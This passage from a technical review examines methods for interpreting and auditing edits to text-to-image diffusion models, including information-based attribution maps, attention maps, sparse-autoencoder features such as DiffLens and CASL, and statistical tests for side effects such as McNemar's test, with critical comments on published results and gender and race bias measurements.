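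Kong and colleagues mostly use the squared formula because its estimates are less noisy, but squaring removes the sign. For a portrait of an old man, the prompts "old" and "young" can both change the noise prediction and produce a bright map. Only the error formula can show that "old" fits the portrait and "young" does not.

Both formulas assume that the denoiser is the ideal predictor described earlier, with and without the prompt. A trained network's two predictions have separate errors, so the estimate can be too high or too low, and Kong and colleagues say that it is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

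### A picture with two pixels

Suppose a picture has one pixel for the face and one for the hair. The face pixel is +1 for women and −1 for men, the hair pixel is +1 for long hair and −1 for short, and all four combinations are equally common. The picture to be measured shows a woman.

Suppose the noisy face pixel is 0 at ᾱ_t = 0.5. The noise in it must be −1 if the clean value is +1, and +1 if the clean value is −1. Without a prompt, the two are equally likely, so the best prediction is 0. With the prompt "woman", the best prediction is −1, so the squared difference is 1. The average squared difference over all possible noise at this level is about 0.45. Adding up these averages over all noise levels and halving the result gives 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is one bit. This is correct because the prompt determines which of two equally likely values the pixel has. The hair pixel's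 total is zero because the prompt doesn't change its noise prediction.

Suppose every woman has long hair and every man has short hair. The word determines both pixels, but they always vary together, so the total is still one bit and each pixel gets half of it. If the prompt already includes "long hair", adding "woman" changes nothing.

| Situation | "Woman", face pixel | "Woman", hair pixel |
|---|---|---|
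| Hair unrelated to gender | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Hair always matches gender | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Hair always matches gender, prompt already says "long hair" | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The face looks the same in all three rows, but its value falls from one bit to zero. A feature spread over many linked pixels can therefore look faint on the map. A value of zero can also mean that the rest of the prompt already implies the word. Kong and colleagues found this with the word "airplane" in a caption that also contained "turboprop". Similarly, "man" might add almost nothing to "a portrait of a king", even though the picture shows a man. Kong and colleagues also found that the conditional information was usually close to zero for more abstract words, such as verbs and adjectives.

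### Matching pictures to captions

Kong and colleagues first tested whether the total information could identify a picture's correct caption. They used ARO, a benchmark that provides the true caption and versions with its parts reordered, and chose the caption with the highest i(x; c). They compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2.1, and with DiffITM, an earlier method that scores captions by a diffusion model's prediction error.

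| Test | Chance | OpenCLIP | DiffITM | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 50% | 64.6% | 62.9% | 72.0% |
| Relations | 50% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 40.1% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 40.5% | 33.2% | 49.3% |

The 69.1 per cent accuracy for relations makes the method look better than it is. This figure is almost exactly the average of the paper's results for 45 relations, with each relation weighted equally. But about 70 per cent of the listed examples concern only "to the left of" and "to the right of", where the method scored 51.2 and 49.3 per cent. Weighting each relation by its number of examples gives an accuracy of about 56 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for OpenCLIP.

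The method did best where only one word order makes sense, scoring 84.1 per cent for "wearing" and 87.3 per cent for "holding". But the squared formula measures how strongly the network responds to a caption, whether or not the response improves its prediction. If the network responds more strongly to "the man is wearing the shirt" than to "the shirt is wearing the man", the method could choose correctly without using the picture.

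### Attention maps

A faster way to link words to places in an image is to use the weights in the cross-attention layers. Diffuse Attention Attribution Maps (DAAM) combine a word's weights from layers of different resolutions into one heat map. This takes little extra time because the network already computes the weights. *Towards Efficient Diffusion-Based Image Editing with Instant Attention Masks* (2024) notes that DiffEdit is slow and uses attention for its editing masks to save time.

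Kong and colleagues compared both kinds of map with human-drawn outlines of objects, using 6,927 pairs of images and captions from the COCO collection. They scored the maps by mean IoU, the overlap measure that Tinaz and colleagues used. With 100 noise levels, attention scored 34.9 per cent and conditional information 33.2 per cent, while marking the whole image scored 14.9 per cent. Computing the attention maps at the noise levels sampled for the information estimate raised the attention score to 42.7 per cent. All these scores are somewhat optimistic, because they chose the cut-off that scored best on the same images.

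An information map concentrates on distinctive details, such as an elephant's eyes, ears and tusks, and it can include places outside the object, such as an aeroplane's vapour trail. A low score for finding objects therefore doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong. For checking an edit, a more useful test is whether the map predicts what will change.

### Removing or swapping a word

Kong and colleagues tested this on real photographs. They used a deterministic sampler with 100 steps to invert each photograph to starting noise under its original caption. They then sampled forwards with one word of the caption removed or replaced, for example "dog" by "cat" or "zebra" by "horse". If a word matters, the new image should differ from the photograph.

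In one example, the caption described a woman on a bed in a hospital. Removing "bed" had no effect, apparently because a caption about a woman in a hospital is enough for the model to generate a bed. The attention map still highlighted the bed, but the conditional information for the word was low.

The numerical test removed words from the captions of 100 photographs and measured the distance between the images before and after each removal. The table gives the correlation of this distance with each measure.

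| Level of comparison | Conditional information | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Individual pixels | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Conditional information was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.34 against 0.24 for attention, but the two measures explain only about 12 and 6 per cent of the variation between images. The paper gives margins of about 0.01 for both correlations, although a correlation of 0.34 from 100 images has a standard error of roughly 0.09. The advantage over attention could therefore be partly chance. The individual examples support that advantage more clearly than the averages do.

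Kong and colleagues generally found that removing a word with low conditional information left the image almost unchanged. High information was a less dependable signal, because the change sometimes spread across the whole picture. They attribute this to feedback between sampling steps. In one such case, the correlation with the changed pixels was 0.25 for the information map and −0.21 for the attention map. In a more favourable case, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.77.

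Maliha and Hougen, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, also test attention maps by removing words from prompts. This is sensible for any map, because a bright region only suggests what would happen without the word.

### Redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

Conditional information is low both when a word does nothing and when another word already provides the same information. Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, try to separate such cases by dividing the information from two words into four parts:

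i(x; w_1, w_2) = r + u_1 + u_2 + s

The redundancy r is information that both words provide. The unique parts u_1 and u_2 are information that only one of the words provides, and the synergy s is information that the words provide only when they appear together. For example, "bat" could mean an animal, but "baseball" and "bat" together specify a piece of sports equipment. When Stable Diffusion drew an animal for a prompt about a "mole" among coworkers, the synergy between "mole" and its context was low.

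To calculate the redundancy, Zawar and colleagues need to know how rare each word is. They get this from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. If h_k is the negative log probability of word k and i_k is the information it carries on its own, then

r = min(h_1, h_2) − min(h_1 − i_1, h_2 − i_2)

u_k = i_k − r

The synergy is the rest of the total. These definitions can give strange results. Suppose "doctor" and "male" are equally rare, with h = 10 bits each, and carry 6 and 2 bits about a picture. The redundancy is 10 − min(4, 8) = 6 bits, although in the ordinary sense the two words can't share more than the 2 bits that "male" carries. The unique information of "male" is then −4 bits. Redundancy can therefore be high just because one of the words is very informative.

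To study bias, Zawar and colleagues combined each of 188 occupations with "male" and "female", generated an image for each of the 376 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and calculated the redundancy between the gender and the occupation. They rescaled all the values to between 0 and 1.

| Occupation | Redundancy with "male" | Redundancy with "female" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.871 | 0.090 |
| Plumber | 0.605 | 0.038 |
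| Judge | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Babysitter | 0.240 | 0.531 |
| Teacher | 0.098 | 0.419 |
| Average of all 188 | 0.286 | 0.194 |

The differences match familiar stereotypes. In a similar test of four ethnic groups, the average redundancy was 0.133 for "Black" and between 0.233 and 0.255 for "Asian", "Hispanic" and "Caucasian". Zawar and colleagues conclude that the model is less likely to generate Black people for any occupation.

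These results don't show how often the model draws each group. Every prompt included a gender or an ethnicity, so the study didn't measure what the model draws when the prompt contains only an occupation, such as "doctor". Each value also comes from a single image, and all the images used the same seed, so the figures for individual occupations could change considerably with another seed. The averages are steadier, but they are hard to interpret because the study defines redundancy in an unusual way. Counting people in images made from neutral prompts, as Friedrich and colleagues did, is a better way to measure each group's share.

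Redundancy maps may be more useful for explaining individual pictures. In one example, the model merged a cow and a giraffe into one animal, and the redundancy between the two words was high around its face. Removing "cow" from the prompt changed the picture very little, even though the attention and conditional information maps for "cow" were bright. Zawar and colleagues give several examples like this but no correlation across many images, so it isn't clear how often redundancy predicts the effect of removing a word better than conditional information does.

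### Models built to attribute their outputs

All the maps so far are applied to a model after training. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, instead change the network so that its output splits into contributions from individual tokens. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, called a bias. A B-cos neuron has no bias and computes

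f(x) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀx

where x is the neuron's input, w its weights and ŵ the weights rescaled to length 1. When B is greater than 1, the neuron gives a large output only if its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights.

For each input, a network of such neurons is equivalent to a single matrix, f(x) = W(x)x. If x contains the prompt's token embeddings, the output is a sum of images, one per token, each showing what that token contributed to every pixel. A token's relevance score is the absolute value of its summed contributions, divided by the total for all tokens.

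A diffusion model doesn't fit this scheme perfectly, since the network also receives the noisy image and the step number, which act like biases. So Bernold and colleagues checked how well the token contributions add up to a generated image. The sum was visibly too dark, but after a brightness correction it closely matched the image, with a mean squared error of 0.0045.

The model was trained on 100,000 captioned pictures of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. Relevance scores averaged 27.8 per cent for "flamingo" and 17.1 for "penguin", compared with 3.0 for "a" and 1.3 for "stock". When the model left out a requested shark, the token "shark" scored only 0.18 per cent. The scores are a promising way to detect missing objects, although the paper shows only one such failure.

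The interpretable network has several drawbacks. It produces images of only 64 × 64 pixels, predicts the clean image instead of the noise, and makes worse pictures than an ordinary network trained on the same data. It also can't be used to check an edit in an existing model, because using it requires training a new model.

Even an exact split doesn't show what removing a word would do, because the matrix W(x) depends on the whole prompt. Removing "woman" would also change the contributions of the other tokens. The relevance score also adds up the contributions before taking the absolute value, so a token that brightens one part of the image and darkens another could get a score near zero. And if the token "woman" contributes to both the face and the hair, someone still has to look at its contribution to recognise that the hair has changed.

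### Testing a suspected side effect

Information estimates can help check for a side effect one already suspects. Suppose an edit towards "woman" seems to make people younger. One could use the error formula to measure how much "young" adds to the prompt "a person" for each image in a same-seed pair. A higher value for the edited image would suggest that the edit made the face look younger, by the model's estimate. The squared formula would not work, because its value could also rise if the face looked older.

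The choice of baseline affects the result. If the model associates youth with women, "young" may fit the edited image better just because it shows a woman. Using "a man" as the baseline for the original image and "a woman" for the edited one reduces this problem. But a woman of thirty may be typical of the women the model draws, so "young" would add little even if the man in the original image was fifty. A sensible check is to try both baselines and compare the results with people's estimates of age.

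This kind of test can detect only side effects that someone thinks to check for. Shi and colleagues found a gender-related feature that turned people sideways, but an information map would have revealed this only if someone had entered words such as "side view". Testing a list of 1,000 words, with 50 noise samples per word, would take at least 50,000 passes through the network for each image. It would still miss some changes because the list had no word for them or the text encoder didn't capture the word's meaning.

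A difference map between the edited and unedited predictions doesn't require a user to list possible changes in words. It could reveal an unexpected change in the background, for example, but a person would have to work out what the change was. Proposing names for the change requires a method that starts from the model's features instead of a user's words.

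## Reading the change from features inside the network

A sparse autoencoder provides a list of features without anyone first choosing which words to test. Shi and colleagues used one in their method, DiffLens, to find the features behind imbalances of gender, age and race. DiffLens edits the network's bottleneck rather than the inputs or the noise prediction, but the same kind of feature list could help check an edit made elsewhere.

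### How DiffLens chooses its features

The method works as follows:

1. Generate images, record their bottleneck features and train a sparse autoencoder on them. It keeps 32 active features out of 4,096 for a model of celebrity portraits, or out of 5,120 for Stable Diffusion. One autoencoder serves all sampling steps.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict gender, age group or race from the bottleneck features.
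3. Generate 1,000 images per attribute and score how much each sparse feature contributes to the classifier's output.
4. Add up the scores over all images and steps, and keep the 30 highest features.
5. During sampling, multiply these features by a factor β, or add β to them, and write the change back into the bottleneck.

The scores in step 3 come from integrated gradients:

S_i = (s_i − s_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂s_i dα

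Here F is the classifier's probability for a group such as "male", s is the image's list of sparse features, and s′ is a baseline, which is all zeros for the face model. The formula averages the gradient as every feature moves in small steps from its baseline to its actual value. An ordinary gradient would be close to zero for any image the classifier already labels with confidence.

With two groups, S_i divides the change in probability among the features in proportion to how much each adds to the classifier's log odds. Each feature adds a fixed amount because the classifier and the autoencoder's decoder are both linear. Suppose "short hair" adds 2 to the log odds of "male", while "moustache" and "side pose" add 1 each. If the log odds start at −2, the three features raise them to 2, and the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88. "Short hair" gets half of this rise, 0.38, and the other two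 get 0.19 each.

A feature therefore scores highly if it is active and its direction overlaps with the classifier's weights. Distribution guidance uses the same kind of classifier but moves the bottleneck features along the classifier's whole direction, whereas DiffLens moves them along 30 directions from the autoencoder.

The last step adds only the difference between the changed and unchanged sparse features:

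h becomes h + W_dec(s̃ − s)

where s̃ contains the changed values. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors therefore don't enter the image. Shi and colleagues use β between 1.4 and 1.5 for gender, 3 for "old" and 5 for "Black". For attributes with more than two groups, they choose a group at random and amplify only its features. They also apply the shift mainly through P_t, following Kwon and colleagues.

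### Results on faces and occupations

For the face model, Shi and colleagues generated 10,000 images per attribute and method. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 500 images for each of four occupations (doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist) and averaged the results. The table gives the Fairness Discrepancy (FD), which measures how far the images are from equal shares of two gender groups, three age groups or four racial groups.

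| Method | Faces: gender | Faces: age | Faces: race | Stable Diffusion: gender | Stable Diffusion: age | Stable Diffusion: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.226 | 0.592 | 0.718 | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Bottleneck editing after Kwon and colleagues | 0.003 | 0.606 | 0.317 | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.048 | 0.511 | 0.494 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Latent Direction | – | – | – | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
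| Fine-tuning | – | – | – | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.002 | 0.401 | 0.447 | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

DiffLens clearly reduces gender imbalance. On the face model, it lowered the FD from 0.226, a split of about 66 to 34, to an almost exactly equal split. Its lead over bottleneck editing (0.002 against 0.003) is far smaller than the sampling error, as is its lead on Stable Diffusion over fine-tuning (0.046 against 0.050).

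Race was harder to balance. On Stable Diffusion, the FD fell only from 0.558 to 0.401, the value expected if one group made up about 60 per cent of the images and the other three shared the rest equally. Latent Direction, which learns a bottleneck vector for each group, reached 0.175. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble identifying some racial features.

The comparison with fine-tuning is unfair on age. Shen and colleagues, who made the fine-tuned model, aimed for a 75:25 split of young and old people, which would score badly against a target of equal shares for three age groups. Their model also has the same image-quality score for gender, age and race, which suggests that Shi and colleagues evaluated a single set of its images three times.

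To check how well the edits preserved each image, they computed the CLIP similarity between the original and edited versions. For gender on Stable Diffusion, DiffLens scored 0.850 and fine-tuning 0.878, at practically the same FD. For age, DiffLens scored 0.878 and Latent Direction 0.815. DiffLens scored highest for race, at 0.910, but a method that leaves a set of images less balanced may also leave more of them unchanged.

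### What the autoencoder and the scores each contribute

In an ablation on the face model, Shi and colleagues edited either ordinary neurons or sparse features, chosen by either activity or attribution score. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to real portraits, where lower is better.

| What the edit changes | Gender FD | FID | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 | 33.4 | – |
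| Most active neurons | 0.190 | 34.3 | 0.806 |
| Most active sparse features | 0.303 | 32.7 | 0.939 |
| Neurons with the highest scores | 0.072 | 41.7 | 0.860 |
| Sparse features with the highest scores (DiffLens) | 0.002 | 31.9 | 0.948 |

The attribution scores identify what affects gender, and the autoencoder makes it possible to change this with less damage to the picture. Choosing the most active sparse features preserved the pictures but made the gender imbalance worse. The ablation doesn't include a control with 30 sparse features chosen at random, which would show how much of the high similarity comes simply from making small, sparse changes.

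The number of features matters little for gender. With 10, 20 and 30 features, the FD was 0.003, 0.001 and 0.002, so 10 would have been enough. Shi and colleagues also conclude that balance gets harder as the autoencoder keeps more active features, but their figures of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.008 are too close together to support this.

### A gender edit made of hair, moustaches and poses

The features that DiffLens selected include "short hair", "moustache", "side pose" and "head down". The pose features probably have high scores because the men in the images turn or lower their heads more often than the women do.

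Unlike an unlabelled vector, a DiffLens edit has parts that a user can inspect and leave out individually. Shi and colleagues show examples in which they control gender separately from side pose, short hair and smiling, but they give no success rates. If this works reliably, someone who wants to generate more male nurses could drop "side pose" from the edit and keep the rest.

An edit can still change traits it wasn't meant to change. When Shi and colleagues edited race, the "Black" direction often gave people short hair. They also report that the directions of their sparse features have an average cosine similarity of 0.04 and a maximum of 0.17. These low values show that the directions differ from one another, but a single direction could still combine youth with long hair.

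### The charge against guidance

Shi and colleagues argue that methods that guide or edit generation undermine the model's internal mechanisms and often make imprecise edits that spoil other parts of the image. Their pictures support this for the competing methods they tested. Distribution guidance sometimes changed a person's race along with gender, and bottleneck editing sometimes made the person older.

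But every method Shi and colleagues compared against, except fine-tuning, acts on the bottleneck layer. They did not test Semantic Guidance, Fair Diffusion, concept algebra or any other edit of the noise prediction. Their results show that changing a few sparse features can be cleaner than changing the whole bottleneck vector, which is a narrower conclusion than the criticism.

The argument from mechanisms is also weak for noise edits. Semantic Guidance uses the whole network to compute ε("woman"), including whatever features represent gender. The resulting noise difference may contain unwanted concepts, but not because the method has bypassed the mechanism. A fair test would apply both methods to the same Stable Diffusion seeds, adjust their strengths until gender changed equally often, and then compare how much age, hair, pose and clothing changed.

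### CASL: choosing the names first

In DiffLens, people name the features after looking at the pictures. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, start from the names. They train a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck features of models without text prompts, treating each position in the feature map as a separate example. For faces, the autoencoder has 65,536 features. They then freeze it and learn a linear map for each concept, from the sparse features z to a bottleneck shift:

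Δh = W z + b

The training uses 1,000 photographs and the kind of CLIP loss that Kwon and colleagues used. The features with the largest weights in W count as the features for smiling. To test one of them, CASL shifts the bottleneck by

Δh = α · z_i · W_i

where W_i is the column of W that belongs to feature i and α is the strength.

He and colleagues present this as a causal test of the feature's meaning, but the formula doesn't quite support that. The direction W_i comes from the CLIP training, whereas the feature's own direction is a column of the autoencoder's decoder. In the edit, z_i controls only where the shift applies and how strongly. An edit that adds a smile therefore shows that W_i produces smiles, but doesn't establish that feature i represented smiling in the original network. Adding the decoder's column, as DiffLens does, would be a more direct test.

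They also checked how well the chosen features detect each concept in photographs. A classifier using only the top feature was right 67 per cent of the time for smiling, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so even with supervision, a single feature detects a concept poorly. With the top 16 features, accuracy rose to 99 per cent for smiling but only 82 per cent for big noses and 86 per cent for youth.

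*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) describes a related method that works on prompt embeddings and reserves a block of features for each concept in advance.

### The Editing Precision Ratio

To measure side effects, He and colleagues propose the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR):

EPR = (average absolute change in the target's score) / (average absolute change in all other attributes' scores)

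The scores are the raw outputs of a classifier trained on celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes. The table gives the EPR for CASL, measured on 32 images per attribute edited with its single top feature, and for two of the five competing methods. Asyrp is the bottleneck method of Kwon and colleagues, and SwiftEdit is a fast text-guided editor.

| Target | Asyrp | SwiftEdit | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|
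| Smiling | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Young | 1.69 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| Beard | 1.74 | 1.26 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

CASL has the highest EPR in every row, including against the three methods left out here. But its edits can still change much more than the intended attribute. The "big nose" edit had an EPR of 1.06, which means it changed the average unrelated attribute almost as much as the nose. After the smiling edit, the person's identity similarity to the original was 0.57, compared with 0.94 when the photograph went through the model without an edit.

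The EPR can also hide a serious side effect because it averages over so many attributes. Suppose an edit moves the target's score by 4 and the scores of 39 other attributes by 0.9 each, which gives an EPR of 4.44. If one of those 39 moved by 4 instead, the EPR would fall only to 4.08. Reporting the change in each attribute separately would be better for bias work.

The choice of classifier matters even more. He and colleagues repeated the measurement with four classifiers, and these are the results for smiling:

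| Classifier | Asyrp | SwiftEdit | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.49 | 4.52 | 3.24 |
| VGG16 | 3.74 | 4.68 | 3.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.37 |

SwiftEdit beats CASL with three of the four classifiers. With ResNet18, the classifier used for the main results, CASL leads every rival on all five attributes, but it leads on only two with VGG16 and one with ViT-B/16. With VGG16, a photograph passed through the model without any edit scored higher for "big nose" than all the edited ones.

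He and colleagues advise readers to interpret the EPR cautiously and to compare its values only within one classifier. Even those comparisons may be unreliable, since which method scores best depends on the classifier. CASL also does well on measures that don't use these classifiers, so its single-feature edits seem to alter the picture less than most rivals' edits do, but its lead in precision is uncertain.

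### Attributing a concept to the network's weights

One can also look for concepts in the network's weights. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimate what would happen if each weight became zero. They measure how strongly a prompt c affects the noise prediction:

J = E ‖ε(∅) − ε(c)‖²

This is the average squared noise difference, which Kong and colleagues add up over noise levels to estimate information. Setting the weight w_i to zero lowers J by approximately

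w_i · ∂J/∂w_i

so a single forward and backward pass gives a score for every weight. For comparison, earlier work on image classifiers that measured such effects directly needed 100,000 evaluations to explain one prediction.

The scores are approximate because weights act together. Suppose the noise difference is the sum of two weights, both equal to 1, so J = (w_1 + w_2)² = 4. Each weight gets a score of 4, for a total of 8, but removing both lowers J by only 4. Nguyen and colleagues removed small random sets of weights 1,000 times and found that the predicted and actual changes correlated well. The predictions may be less accurate for the highest-scoring weights, which may interact more than random ones.

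They then removed about 0.1 per cent of the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net to erase one kind of object at a time. With the church weights removed, a classifier recognised a church in 1.6 per cent of the images that should have shown one, down from 76.2 per cent. Accuracy for the nine other kinds of object fell from 78.4 to 73.5 per cent. Removing the garbage-truck weights lowered accuracy for the other objects more, from 77.4 to 63.7 per cent.

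Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is stored in a small number of weights and that removing them has little effect on other concepts, but both claims need qualification. After the erasure, specially designed prompts could still make the model draw parachutes in about half of attempts, so some of the knowledge remained. Erasing Rembrandt's style also affected pictures in Caravaggio's style, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some weights serve several concepts.

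They also found weights that suppress a concept. Removing those for "cassette player" raised the share of recognisable cassette players from 7.2 to 27.6 per cent. For these weights, they based J on the model's error on five real photographs instead of the noise difference.

Component attribution can't list what an input or noise edit changed, because the weights are the same in both runs. It could still show whether two concepts depend on the same weights. If the highest-scoring weights for "woman" and "young" largely overlapped, an edit towards one could plausibly produce the other too. One could test this by removing the shared weights and seeing whether both concepts became weaker. The experiments on objects and painters don't include gender or age.

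### Auditing an edit with a same-seed pair

Sparse features are better suited to this task because they change from image to image. An audit of an edit labelled "woman" could work as follows:

1. Generate a same-seed pair, with and without the edit.
2. Record the bottleneck features at every step of both runs, and encode them with the same sparse autoencoder.
3. Subtract the unedited run's sparse features from the edited run's.
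4. Repeat this for a few hundred seeds and list the features that change consistently.
5. Look at images in which the listed features are strongly active, and name them.
6. Run the edit again while holding one suspicious feature at its unedited value, and check whether the side effect disappears.

The list could include "side pose" even if nobody had thought to test for it. The sixth step is necessary because a feature can change along with the hair without causing the hair to change. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that interpreting a feature does not establish that one can use it to control generation.

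Any disturbance will change some features, so the audit should also include random edits of the same size and discard the features that respond to those. With 5,120 features and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, up to about 256 could appear on the list by chance. Retesting the listed features on new seeds would remove most of these false positives.

A new prompt or a change to x_t affects the bottleneck features at the same step, but a change to the noise prediction happens after the network has run, so it can't affect them until the next step. From then on, the features reflect both the edit and the network's response to it.

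This might help distinguish the two explanations for long hair in the imagined pair. After a single-step edit, one would track the "long hair" feature through the later steps. A gradual rise would suggest that later sampling added the hair. An immediate rise is harder to interpret, because the network might predict long hair as soon as the noisy image looks slightly more like a woman.

For Semantic Guidance, one can also examine the edit before applying it by comparing the sparse features from the pass with the prompt "woman" to those from the pass with the empty prompt. This comparison would miss some differences because the prompt also enters the U-Net after the bottleneck.

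No published study appears to audit an input or noise edit by listing the named features that differ within same-seed pairs. The closest work examines models after a concept has been erased. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) probes these models with sparse autoencoders. *SharedSAE* (2026) learns one dictionary of features for several parts of the U-Net and all sampling steps, and uses it to trace leftover concepts and those that replace the erased one. A shared dictionary would suit an audit because it could follow concepts throughout sampling, whereas Tinaz and colleagues needed separate autoencoders for the early, middle and final stages.

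One result suggests that the audit may be difficult. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) tested whether changes in five selected sparse features reveal the category of an edit. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Features from two kinds of autoencoder scored 0.513 and 0.547, and most of the little information they held came from the size of the change, not from which features changed. A full list of features could do better than five, but even the change in the original activations scored only 0.570, though it reached 0.615 at the start of sampling.

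### Whether the features can be trusted

An audit would be of little use if a second autoencoder, trained on the same data, produced a different list of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier research in which two training runs shared as few as 30 per cent of their features. They measure agreement by pairing each feature in one run with a feature in the other to give the highest average cosine similarity. Autoencoders that keep only the k largest features, as DiffLens does, reached an average similarity of about 0.80 on a small language model.

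Agreement was higher for common features. In one comparison, average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common. If diffusion models behave similarly, "smile" may be a stable feature while a feature for a rarely drawn ethnic group may not be, which would be a problem for work on bias. The figure of 0.80 may not carry over to diffusion models, since all these measurements come from artificial data and language models.

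Some researchers reply that sparse features are only a convenient way to divide up activations, so they see no reason to expect one correct set. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is unrealistic but argue that stable features are more useful for scientific claims. In practice, an auditor can train three or more autoencoders and report only the features that recur. This removes features that appear by chance in one training run, but not errors that every run shares. For example, if most women in the training images are young, all the autoencoders might learn the same feature for "young woman".

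Feature names are another weak point, because people assign them after looking at a few pictures. Someone who expects a gender feature may call it "feminine face" when it responds mainly to make-up. Xu and colleagues make names easier to check by collecting the image patches that activate each feature most strongly and matching them with written descriptions. CASL fixes the names in advance but relies on CLIP to determine what counts as "young". The best test of a name is whether it predicts what happens in new images. For example, one person could name the feature, and another who hasn't seen the name could describe what changes when the feature gets stronger.

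DiffLens's attribution scores also reflect the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier uses short hair to recognise men, "short hair" will get a high score whether or not one considers it part of gender. The problem is worse on the face model because Shi and colleagues used FairFace both to label the classifier's training images and to count men and women in the results. An edit that exploited one of FairFace's errors would therefore look successful. Using a different classifier or human raters for the final count would reduce this risk. The audit described above avoids part of the problem because it lists every feature that changes, without needing a gender classifier to select them.

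It can still miss changes that the autoencoder doesn't represent. In Stable Diffusion, Shi and colleagues found that reconstruction preserved most of the picture but sometimes lost parts of the background. An audit with their autoencoder might therefore overlook an edit that moved female doctors from a hospital to a living room. One can measure how much is missing by comparing the actual change in the bottleneck, Δh, with the part that the sparse features explain:

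unexplained share = ‖Δh − W_dec Δs‖² / ‖Δh‖²

If this share were 40 per cent, even a perfectly named list would leave much of the change unidentified.

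## Testing the images for the intended change and for side effects

Checking the finished images works for any edit, needs no access to the network, and may reveal obvious changes that a sparse autoencoder fails to represent. But the result depends on who or what labels the images, and labelling errors can be more common for some groups of people than for others.

### A procedure for same-seed pairs

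For an edit labelled "woman", the check could run as follows:

1. Write down the target and the concepts that should stay fixed.
2. Generate a few hundred same-seed pairs, with the same sampler, number of steps and guidance scale for both images in each pair.
3. Label both images for every concept on the list. Use the same tool for both, and don't tell the labeller which image is the edited one.
4. Count how often the target changed as intended.
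5. Test every other concept for a change.
6. Repeat at several strengths.
7. Repeat with new seeds and new prompts.
8. Repeat with a random shift of the noise prediction, equal in size to the edit.

The list should come before the images because it defines what counts as a side effect. Someone who decides this afterwards may be tempted to excuse any change the edit made.

The list should also include concepts with no obvious link to the target. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight models, using prompts that differed only in the emotion they named. Asking for an angry person raised the share of faces that looked 40 to 59 years old from 7.5 to 53.8 per cent. Checking only facial expressions would have missed the change in age. For "woman", a reasonable list would include age, ethnicity, hair length, glasses, expression,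 pose, clothing, signs of occupation and background.

Some of the unedited images will already show women. These pairs don't belong in the success rate for the target, but they can reveal side effects. If glasses disappear in these pairs too, the edit can remove glasses without changing anyone's gender.

### Glasses in 200 pairs

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone edits 200 images towards "woman" and records who wears glasses:

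| | Glasses after | No glasses after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses before | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| No glasses before | 3 | 167 | 170 |
| **Total** | **18** | **182** | **200** |

McNemar's test uses only the 18 pairs in which the label changed. If the edit had no systematic effect on glasses, each of these pairs would be equally likely to lose them or gain them, like a coin toss. The probability of three or fewer gains in 18 tosses is

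(1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2¹⁸ = 988 / 262,144 ≈ 0.0038

Doubling this probability to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.008. The share of people with glasses fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10 points).

Using the pairs makes the test more sensitive. Treating the 30 and the 18 as counts from two unrelated sets of 200 images would give p ≈ 0.065, and many people would conclude that nothing had happened.

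An average similarity score could hide the side effect. If the pairs' similarity would otherwise average 0.900, and a change in glasses lowers a pair's similarity by 0.03, the 18 changes reduce the average only to 0.897. The score also doesn't show whether the edit added or removed glasses.

McNemar's test detects only a net change. If the edit removed glasses from 15 people and added them to 15 others, p would be 1 even though 30 people had changed. The number of changed pairs is therefore worth reporting along with the p-value.

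A small sample can also miss rare side effects. Even if all the changes go in the same direction, there must be at least six for p to fall below 0.05. If a concept never changes in 200 pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

### Testing many concepts at once

Suppose the list has 20 concepts and the edit affects none of them. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

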